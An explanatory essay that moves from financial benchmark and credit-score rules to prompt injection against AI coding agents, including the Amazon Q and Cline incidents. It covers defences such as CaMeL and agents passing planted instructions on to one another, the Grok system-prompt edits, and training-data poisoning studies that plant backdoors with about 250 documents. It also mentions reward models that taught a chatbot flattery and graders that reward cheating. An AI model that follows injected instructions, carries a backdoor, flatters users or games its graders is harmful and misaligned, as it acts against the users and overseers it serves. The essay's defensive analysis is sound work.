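The EU Benchmarks Regulation, which has applied since 2018, sets rules for who may submit data to financial benchmarks and how. A benchmark's administrator must base it on actual transactions where these are available and suitable, which leaves less room for opinion. The administrator must also write a code of conduct for contributors that covers who may submit data. Banks and other supervised contributors must control who makes their submissions, keep records and manage conflicts of interest. Where proportionate, they must also have someone senior to the submitter sign off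 submissions. For interest-rate benchmarks, submitters must work in a different place from traders of interest-rate derivatives. If the data come from a trading department, the administrator must find other sources that corroborate them.

These rules separate duties, and national regulators must be able to fine a company that breaks them at least €1 million or 10% of its annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fines give banks a reason to be careful but also a reason to stop contributing, and each departure increases the influence of the banks that remain. The regulation therefore lets authorities require banks to keep contributing to a critical benchmark for up to five years.

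An amendment that took effect in January 2026 exempted most smaller benchmarks from these requirements. The rules still apply to critical and significant benchmarks, and to certain commodity and climate benchmarks. A benchmark is generally significant if financial products worth at least €50 billion refer to it. This concentrates supervision where a false submission would cost the most in total, though a false figure in a small benchmark can cost an individual contract holder just as much as one in a large benchmark.

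LIBOR is no longer published. Its last major panel, for the dollar, closed in June 2023, and most new contracts use rates calculated from completed transactions. A bank can still influence such a rate, but only by making trades with real money.

### When a credit score is already the decision

Nobody doubted that LIBOR determined what borrowers paid, but credit agencies have long maintained that they only supply a number and that the lender decides. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, made this argument when a woman whom the court papers call OQ complained about her score. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase some of it that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal which factors it used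 or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

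The court read "decision" in the article broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, so the processing condition was also met. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The score therefore affected OQ significantly, even though SCHUFA had no power to refuse her a loan.

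The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. She could ask the bank, but the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The judgment does not ban credit scores. An automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person must also be able to contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The German judges had doubted whether German law validly authorised such decisions, and the court left that question to them.

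That German law did contain a useful rule about inputs. Companies report unpaid debts to credit agencies, and a false report can lower someone's score. The law let a debt count only in certain circumstances, such as when a court had confirmed it or the debtor had expressly acknowledged it. A debt could also count if the debtor had been sent at least two written reminders, four weeks had passed since the first, the debtor had been warned that the debt might affect her credit record, and she had not disputed it. So a company could not damage a customer's score simply by reporting a bill that she had disputed and refused to pay because it was wrong.

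The judgment's main difficulty is that the same score can be a decision at one bank and only information at another. Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that a credit agency has to inform people about automated decisions before it knows how its customers will use the score. He suggests treating every credit score as a decision. US law already requires credit agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the score is for. His rule would be simpler to apply, but it would also impose the duties on an agency whose customers barely look at its scores.

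A high refusal rate also does not prove that the score caused the refusals. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores but would have refused 60% of them based on its own records. The score's input power is then 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, which is substantial but much lower than the refusal rate. The Court of Justice relied on the German court's finding about refusals and did not make this comparison. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* stresses that national courts must establish in each case whether the score played a determining role.

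Later cases have dealt with what people can find out and what they must prove. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month. It held that a credit agency must explain in plain terms the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. If the agency claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the agency's interest against the woman's.

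On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the judgments in four cases about SCHUFA's explanations and sent them back to Dresden for a new hearing, as n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports. According to Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, people can demand details of the calculation if the score was decisive in a company's decision about a contract. SCHUFA does not have to disclose anything more for now, but Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, notes that the court also made it easier for consumers to prove their case. This helps because applicants normally cannot see how much weight a bank gave to their scores.

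In the commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) considers the rulings dangerous for the future. They attracted little attention because SCHUFA is already replacing the scoring model at issue. But a test based on a company's reliance on the score will apply to the new model too. It gives people the strongest right to an explanation only after a score has counted against them, so someone who wants to correct an error before applying for a mortgage may have to rely on weaker rights.

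### Requiring two suppliers to agree

All these systems try to check or regulate a supplier who can change the result alone. Apple designed a system in which no single supplier could add an entry to the list it relied on. In August 2021, the company announced that iPhones would compare photographs with a list of known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. The phone would compare digital fingerprints, short codes calculated so that resized or slightly altered copies of an image usually produce the same code. Critics feared that a government would secretly add fingerprints of political images and use the system to find dissidents.

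Apple replied that it would use a fingerprint only if at least two child-safety organisations operating under different governments had supplied it independently. If an American organisation added a picture of a protest banner, Apple would not use its fingerprint unless a foreign organisation added the same picture. Apple's staff could look at an account's matching images only after about 30 matches, and they would have to confirm that the images showed abuse before reporting anyone. Apple also planned to publish a code that identified the whole list of fingerprints, so that users and auditors could confirm that every phone had the same list.

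The two-supplier rule could remove honest mistakes as well as malicious entries. If each organisation wrongly listed one in 1,000 of the innocent images it reviewed, and their mistakes were independent, both would list only one in a million of the innocent images they both reviewed. A shared source would weaken this protection, as it would for the agencies that vet US targets. For example, one police force might have sent both organisations the same mislabelled file. Apple's condition about jurisdictions reduced the risk that one government controlled both suppliers, but two allied governments could still have cooperated.

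The rule also excludes genuine images that only one organisation knows about. If each of two organisations held 60% of the known abuse images, chosen independently, only 36% would be on both lists. This was probably acceptable for Apple, since anyone with a large collection would still be likely to have 30 matching images. The rule would work less well for the terrorist watchlist, since only one agency might know about a dangerous person.

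Requiring agreement also makes it easier to remove entries. If a fingerprint must be on both lists, either organisation can disable it by deleting its own copy. A corrupt employee at one organisation could not frame a dissident but might be able to protect an abuser. If there were three organisations and any two had to agree, a fingerprint on all three lists would remain active after one organisation deleted it, and no organisation could activate a fingerprint alone.

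Within two weeks of Apple's announcement, security researchers found an early version of the fingerprinting software on existing iPhones, and they soon produced pairs of different images with the same fingerprint. Apple said this was not the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such matches. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022 without ever using it, so nobody knows how well the two-supplier rule would have worked.

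The rule would not have constrained Apple, which could have changed it in a software update, or a government that could order Apple to change it. In 2021, Apple promised to refuse any such demand. Two years later, when a child-safety group asked why it had abandoned its scanning plan, Apple answered that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

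## Who may instruct an AI agent, and through which channel

Somebody who sneaked a fingerprint onto Apple's list could only have made phones search for a picture. An AI agent's inputs are not limited to one effect. Its language model receives one long text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of any emails, web pages or files the agent has opened. If an email contains a sentence that looks like a request, the model may carry it out, even if the user only asked for a summary.

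*Prompt injection* occurs when an agent wrongly follows an instruction in the material it reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such instructions already appear on public web pages. Anyone who can add text to material an agent reads may therefore be able to instruct it, even though nobody decided to allow this.

How much that permission matters depends on what the agent can do. If a chatbot has no tools, an injected sentence can do little more than spoil its answer. If the agent can send email, spend money or publish software, whoever wrote the sentence may be able to do those things with the user's access rights.

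### Theories from before language models

Computer scientists were working on how to keep untrusted inputs from corrupting trusted systems long before AI agents existed. In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba gave every program and every piece of data an integrity level. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data below its own level or write data above it. For example, a highly trusted payroll program cannot read a file that any clerk can edit, and a less trusted program cannot change the payroll. Low-trust data therefore cannot alter high-trust data, even through a chain of programs.

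Biba also described a looser policy. A program may read anything, but its level falls to that of the least trusted data it has read:

new level of program = min(old level, level of data read)

Suppose a user's request has level 3, a colleague's file level 2 and a public web page level 1, and only a program at level 3 may send email. An agent that starts at level 3 and opens the web page falls to level 1 and can no longer send email. This would prevent a stranger's web page from causing the agent to send email as the user, but it would also prevent the agent from reading a hotel's website and then emailing to book a room. Much of what people want from agents involves reading text by strangers and then acting on the user's behalf.

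*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) describes a way for a trusted system to accept outside data, modeled on bookkeeping. People may change important records only through certified procedures, and the system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which records. Each procedure also writes a log that lets an auditor reconstruct what happened. A procedure that receives outside data must either turn them into a valid record or reject them, whatever they contain.

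Clark and Wilson combined certified procedures with separation of duties. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it, and a company should not let the same employee order goods, confirm their delivery and pay for them. These rules suit an accounts department because an engineer can certify a procedure that accepts only a date and an amount, but nobody yet knows how to certify that a language model will behave properly whatever text it reads.

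Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) explains why ordinary access controls don't prevent the problem. A company had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it stored usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. When one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records, because its permission covered everything in that directory.

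In Hardy's example, the user had no right to change a file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy's solution was to attach permissions to requests, so that a user who names a file also gives the compiler his own right to write to it, and the compiler uses only that right for his output. An AI agent can become a confused deputy in the same way. If a stranger's email leads it to forward a private document, the mail server allows the message because the agent has permission to send it.

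### How outsiders altered Amazon's coding assistant

Software projects had to deal with confused deputies early because many accept proposals from the public. A project usually keeps its code in a *repository*, often on the hosting service GitHub. On a public repository, anyone with an account can normally open an *issue*, such as a bug report, or a *pull request*, which proposes a change to the code. Only people with *write access* can add the change. A pull request is therefore a nomination, as long as nothing acts on it before someone checks it.

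Amazon's cloud business, AWS, did not meet that condition in July 2025 with Amazon Q Developer, its AI coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS (2025), an automated build service ran the code in outsiders' pull requests while holding the project's access token, a credential that works like a password, and an outsider obtained the token this way. AWS acknowledged in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that the token gave more access than it should have. The outsider used it to add code to the repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

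The intruder designed the code to call Amazon's Q command-line agent on users' computers, according to INCIBE's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-8217* (2025). Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) reports that the commands were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from working, so no customer lost anything. It replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

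The attack relied on two confused deputies. The build service had the project's permission to change the code, and it ran a stranger's proposal. The agent on each user's computer had that user's permissions, and the stranger tried to give it orders. A person could have stopped the attack between these two steps, but nobody had to approve the new code before customers received it, and they were protected only because the intruder made a mistake.

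AWS now strongly advises customers against automatically building pull requests from untrusted contributors, because code in a build can access anything the build environment can. Customers can instead limit automatic builds to a list of trusted users. After researchers demonstrated a misconfiguration, AWS (2026) audited all its open-source repositories on GitHub and stressed that the filters enforcing such a list must match only the users on it.

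### How a bug report could reach Cline's releases

The outsider at Amazon submitted code, which programmers know to be dangerous, but at Cline, an open-source coding assistant, the title of a bug report was enough to create the same kind of risk. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up Anthropic's model Claude to respond to new GitHub issues. Each new issue started an agent with access to the repository and a broad set of tools (The Hacker News, 2026). SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* adds that the agent could run commands and edit files, and that any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue.

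The agent only had to sort and answer bug reports. But the security researcher Adnan Khan found that the job running it was not properly separated from the job that published Cline's releases. A stranger who steered the agent could therefore get the credentials for publishing software to all Cline users. According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the maintainers ignored Khan's last email on 7 February 2026. He published his findings two days later, and they fixed the problem in about 30 minutes.

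On 17 February, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a public security advisory, says that the release differed from the genuine one only in that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that Cline's users had not asked for. Users downloaded the release about 4,000 times in the eight hours before the maintainers withdrew it. The advisory rates the severity as low, and OpenClaw did not start running by itself. But the intruder could have used the same token to distribute something much more harmful.

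The Hacker News treats the theft as an exploit of the weakness Khan had found, but SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. The timeline also attributes a series of test issues, the last on 31 January, to the attacker. If this is right, the attacker was at work before Khan published anything, so his disclosure did not cause the attack.

A publishing token still worked eight days after the maintainers had deleted the faulty workflow, because they had not cancelled every credential that could have passed through it. They have since revoked the token and adopted a publishing method in which GitHub confirms the identity of the automated job that produces a release. Henrik Plate, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, told The Hacker News that projects should also disable publishing with the older kind of token. Otherwise, a thief could keep using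 one.

### Who may start a coding agent

Cline used Claude Code Action, Anthropic's tool for running Claude in GitHub repositories. According to the tool's documentation page *Security*, by default only people with write access to a repository can start it, and bots cannot. A project can also admit some or all users without write access, but the page calls this a significant security risk and recommends it only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as adding labels to issues. Contrary to this advice, Cline had given everyone access to an agent with broad powers.

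The default matters because Anthropic tells people who install its GitHub app to let it read and change files, issues and pull requests. A stranger could gain much more by working through such an agent than someone who already has write access. Allowing every bot can also let strangers in, because outsiders may be able to create apps that open issues or post comments on a public repository.

GitHub's own system, Agentic Workflows, entered public preview on 11 June 2026, according to KDnuggets' *Getting Started with GitHub Agentic Workflows*. By default, it also lets only people with the write, maintain or admin role start an agent. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* recommends the write role for people who actively contribute code and the triage role for people who manage issues without write access. The default therefore stops a volunteer with the triage role, who can sort bug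 reports by hand, from starting an agent to do it. This restriction seems reasonable because an agent with write access could do much more than the volunteer.

Projects can also limit the agent's powers even when a trusted person calls it. OpenWrt, an operating system for routers, has a workflow called *Claude Code Review* that starts Claude only when an owner, member or collaborator writes a particular command in a comment on a pull request. The workflow's GitHub permissions let Claude read the code and comment on the pull request. Claude could not use them to change the code, even if a misleading pull request deceived it.

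However, rules about who may start an agent do not determine whose text it reads. If a maintainer asks an agent to review a stranger's pull request, the maintainer passes the check, but the stranger wrote most of what the agent will read. GitHub Next's *Agentic Workflows* describes a feature for this problem, *integrity filtering*, which limits what the agent may see based on the text author's relationship to the project and how the text has been vetted. Trust ultimately rests on the maintainers' endorsement.

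This resembles Biba's ban on reading less trusted data, plus one of Clark and Wilson's certified procedures, because a maintainer's endorsement can make a stranger's work more trusted. But an agent has to read strangers' bug reports to sort them, so for that job a project has to let the text in and limit what the agent can do afterwards.

GitHub therefore gives its agents read-only access by default. To change anything, an agent must use *safe outputs*, GitHub's term for actions approved in advance. The agent writes a structured request, for example to post a comment, and a separate job with its own limited permissions carries it out. If the agent wants to change code, GitHub recommends that this job open a pull request for a person to review. A project can still give an agent direct write access. Under the defaults, a stranger who misled an agent sorting Cline's bug reports might have caused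 it to post a foolish comment, but the agent would have had no permission to publish a release.

### How AI companies tell models to rank their sources

Agents outside software projects often have no maintainers or repository roles. AI companies therefore also train models to give different sources different weight. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, sets out six levels of authority.

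| Level | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override in a conversation |
| System | Other rules from OpenAI, which can vary by product or user |
| Developer | The customer who builds a product on the model |
| User | The person using the product |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which context alone can override |
| No authority | Quoted text, attached files, images, web pages, other tool results and the model's own earlier messages |

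The model should first identify every possible instruction and assign each one the authority level of the message or rule that contains it. It should then discard any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one or that a later one at the same level replaces. The model can use text with no authority as information when answering, but must not follow instructions in it. For example, it should treat a command on a web page as a fact about the page.

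These levels depend on the channel through which text arrives, and the developer's software controls that channel. A programmer can therefore give outsiders a powerful input permission by choosing the wrong format. For example, if a shop's programmer pastes customers' emails into the developer's message without marking them as quotations, a customer who writes "the shop offers free delivery" may appear to speak for the shop. OpenAI strongly advises developers to put such text in specially marked blocks, because it may otherwise be extremely difficult for the model to distinguish from the developer's own words.

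Users can also pass on their authority. If an employee tells an agent to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki, everyone who can edit that page may be able to instruct the agent. OpenAI uses this example and says the model should ask the employee to confirm any instruction that would weaken the security of the company's accounts. Sometimes users delegate authority without saying so. A programmer who asks for a new feature normally expects the agent to follow the project's AGENTS file, which contains directions for AI agents.

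For these cases, OpenAI asks the model to use judgment. The model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about those that might be intended but could do serious damage. It should also trust an AGENTS file in the current project more than a stray file in a downloads folder. This is sensible, but it gives everyone who can edit the AGENTS file standing permission to instruct other people's agents.

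Software can grant a similar permission even if the model judges well. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. The user might have thought he was only agreeing to look at code.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, makes a similar distinction. As The Decoder explains, it names three *principals* whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the constitution says the order is not a strict hierarchy, and operators cannot remove certain protections for users. Claude should treat documents, search results and tool outputs as information. If a user shares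 an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but not follow them directly.

A ranking that a model learns in training is less reliable than a file permission, because a trained model refuses only some unauthorised instructions, while a working operating system refuses every unauthorised change to a file. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Training cannot cover every situation, and OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. The rules also keep changing. For example, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced additional rules for users aged 13 to 17.

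### How CaMeL handles an email

Engineers can also build the agent so that untrusted text never reaches the part that chooses actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to use one model to plan and another to read the untrusted text.

Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for at our last meeting." Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, which several people can edit. An ordinary agent would read the notes before deciding what to do next, so it might follow an instruction that somebody had planted there.

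In CaMeL, a *planning model* receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program with four steps: find the notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document, and email it to that address. The program fixes which actions can happen and in what order. It may contain alternatives, such as "if there are no notes, tell the user", and the notes can affect which alternative applies, but they cannot add an action.

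An ordinary program called an *interpreter* then carries out the plan. It passes the notes to a *quarantined model*, which has no tools. This model reads the notes and returns an address and a document name. If the notes contain a planted instruction to delete the user's files, the instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but the model cannot delete anything.

The person who edited the notes could still replace Bob's address with her own. To guard against this, CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend the design. The interpreter checks a security policy before it sends the email. If the document's label allows only the user and Bob to read it, the policy can block sending it to anyone else. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also gives an altered recipient address as an example of what CaMeL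 can block.

The editor can still change the document's name to that of another document Bob may read. The policy would allow this, and Bob would receive the wrong file. CaMeL has reduced her permission from giving instructions to supplying a factual record. That is a large improvement, but a wrong record can be enough to cause a disaster, as the strike on the school in Minab showed. The policies also create a new permission, because whoever writes them or decides who may read a document now controls what the agent can send.

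Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted prompt injections. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks.

Losing one task in twelve seems acceptable for an agent that can move money, but perhaps not for one that only summarises the news. The loss may also be greater for some kinds of work. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a colleague's to-do list, the planning model cannot write the steps without reading the list. The same problem arises when a coding agent has to follow an AGENTS file. The user could approve each new action instead, but approval fatigue would weaken the protection.

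### Agents that instruct other agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, but companies increasingly use one agent to divide a job among several others. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested groups in which every agent used CaMeL and found that the groups were not secure.

In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. A second agent fetched the applications from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction. Both agents correctly treated the instruction as data and kept to their plans. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to a third agent, which treated the coordinator as its user and trusted the whole request. The third agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

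Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. In Biba's terms, the text entered the system at a low level of trust and reached the highest level only because one agent passed it to another. Clark and Wilson would have required a certified procedure for that transfer.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions, which come only from trusted sources, and another for data, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot read. The data channel also carries labels recording where the data came from. They compared the designs on a version of AgentDojo adapted for groups of agents, using five language models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

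Attackers can easily repeat an attack that succeeds 12.9% of the time. If each attempt were independent, five attempts would give them about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The 0.2% rate is an average over the attacks in the benchmark, so it understates the risk from an attacker who knows about the gap between agents. Such an attacker would choose an attack that used the gap, as the researchers did.

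They also argue mathematically that the gap is almost unavoidable. Under mild assumptions, any group of two or more agents connected in this way can fail if one tool returns untrusted data, even though each agent is secure by itself. In another test, separate CaMeL protection blocked an attack that depended on taking over one particular agent. The attack failed in all five trials, but that result is statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%. The better reason to expect the defence to work is that the planted text never reached the planning model.

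Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the less protected systems, but the loss tended to shrink with more capable models and was modest for the strongest ones. The researchers ran all the agents without security policies, so their results cover who can choose an agent's actions, not who can alter an address or a file name. The design also trusts whatever the user types to the first agent, so if the user pastes in a stranger's message without reading it carefully, the stranger's words reach the planning model directly.

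## Who may change the instructions and training data of a model

An instruction hidden in an email can mislead the agent that reads it. A sentence in a chatbot's *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user writes to it, can change the answers everyone gets. Altering the model's training can have an equally wide effect and is harder to trace, because there is no sentence to find and delete.

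### The changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on his social network, X. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change after users complained. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made it "because they thought it would help". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he blamed a recent recruit from OpenAI. According to eWeek, Babuschkin said that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation and that code reviewers had missed the change. xAI's existing review process therefore failed to stop an instruction that protected the company's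 owner from criticism.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X, according to xAI's statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. It later also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and xAI attributed that answer to the same edit, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

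xAI called the edit unauthorised. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made it had circumvented the review process. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change them without a review, and have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. But heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person had been able to edit the prompt unnoticed, so outsiders could not judge whether the new checks would close the gap.

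The remedies did not prevent a worse incident two months later. In early July, xAI itself instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). xAI also added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. The company then withdrew changes to the prompt, according to *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025). xAI later blamed a software update, live for 16 hours, that it said had led Grok to imitate users' extremist posts.

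Publishing the prompts helped, because outsiders could read the new lines and criticise them. xAI designed its review rule to stop employees from acting alone, but in July the company itself chose the new wording. The monitoring team does not seem to have helped xAI respond faster either. The company fixed the May problem within hours, while the July update stayed live for 16 hours. Grok may have misbehaved for only part of that time.

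People also cannot explain every strange answer by reading the published prompt. In November 2025, Grok's answers to users described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed users for manipulating it, but the answers might also have come from its training.

### Who supplies training data

In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text using a huge collection, most of it from the web. Anyone who owns a website, edits Wikipedia or comments in a public forum may contribute to this collection. Companies filter what they collect, so publishing a page does not guarantee that it will be used, but nobody could read more than a tiny fraction of the pages.

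Putting content into a training dataset can be cheap. Some datasets store the web addresses of images rather than the images themselves, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and change what appears at those addresses. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites an estimate that controlling 0.01% of one such dataset, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images, would cost about $60 this way.

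The company then trains the model on examples of good answers, many written by contractors. Contractors also compare pairs of answers, and their choices train a *reward model*, a program that scores new answers during further training. A contractor who prefers flattering answers may therefore make the model flatter its users. Users can have the same effect. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

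In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Engineers or outside suppliers write the tasks and the scoring rules, called *graders*. If a grader gives full marks to code that passes a test by cheating, the model learns to cheat. One faulty grader can score a vast number of attempts, so permission to edit it is closer to permission to change a threshold than to add a name to a list.

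AI models also write training examples and grade answers. OpenAI therefore wants its staff to be able to trace every use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, including any training data it generated, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Otherwise, a misaligned model could keep influencing later models after OpenAI had stopped using it.

### The experiment with 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that *poisoning*, the deliberate corruption of training data, required an attacker to control a certain percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

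They tried to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred randomly chosen *tokens*, the word fragments that models process. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The gibberish is harmless, and researchers can measure it without further training.

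Souly and colleagues trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models trained on proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, though the researchers also varied the amount of clean text for the two smallest sizes. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random and trained each combination three times. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, even though the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

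They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training on selected examples. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

The experiment left large gaps. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In another test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Leading companies' models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not have to get them past a company's filters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that producing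 gibberish is far simpler than following a hidden policy of stealing data, which might take many more documents to plant.

### Why a constant count gives small suppliers power

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The table uses that length to compare the old assumption with the experiment's result.

| Model | Training tokens | Documents needed if the attacker needs a 0.1% share | Documents that sufficed in the experiment |
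|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | about 7,000 | 250 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 250 |
| Hypothetical larger model | 10 trillion | about 6 million | not tested |

If attackers needed to control a fixed share of the training data, a large publisher or the company's own data team might supply enough, but a blogger would not, and each new batch of clean data would reduce the blogger's influence. But if attackers need only a fixed number of documents, one blogger, contractor or junior engineer can write enough. Adding more data then gives attackers more places to put their documents without requiring them to write more.

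Some common precautions also become much weaker. A company might cap each supplier at 1% of its data, but 250 documents fall far below that limit. Spot checks would probably miss them too. If the largest model's training text consisted of 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and staff read 100,000 of them at random, they would have about a 9% chance of seeing any of the 250.

The result does not give a blogger control over everything a model does. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model became at predicting ordinary text. The damage roughly followed

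damage ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. So a saboteur who wants to make a model worse at everything still needs a substantial share. A backdoor is probably easier to plant because its trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so the clean text teaches the model nothing that contradicts it.

### Whether later training removes the poison

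In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed the main gap in the 2025 study. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from an address an attacker would control. The attacker could change the script at any time without tampering with the model again.

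Many of the poisoned documents looked like routine technical notes that stated the rule in ordinary prose. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on that company's computers without the attacker doing anything. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, a model with 4 billion parameters ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The rate was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's rate was 10.5%.

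The three stages of clean training barely weakened the largest model's file-path backdoor. Ordinary tests would not have revealed it either, because after pretraining the poisoned models of that size scored 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one scored 58.3%.

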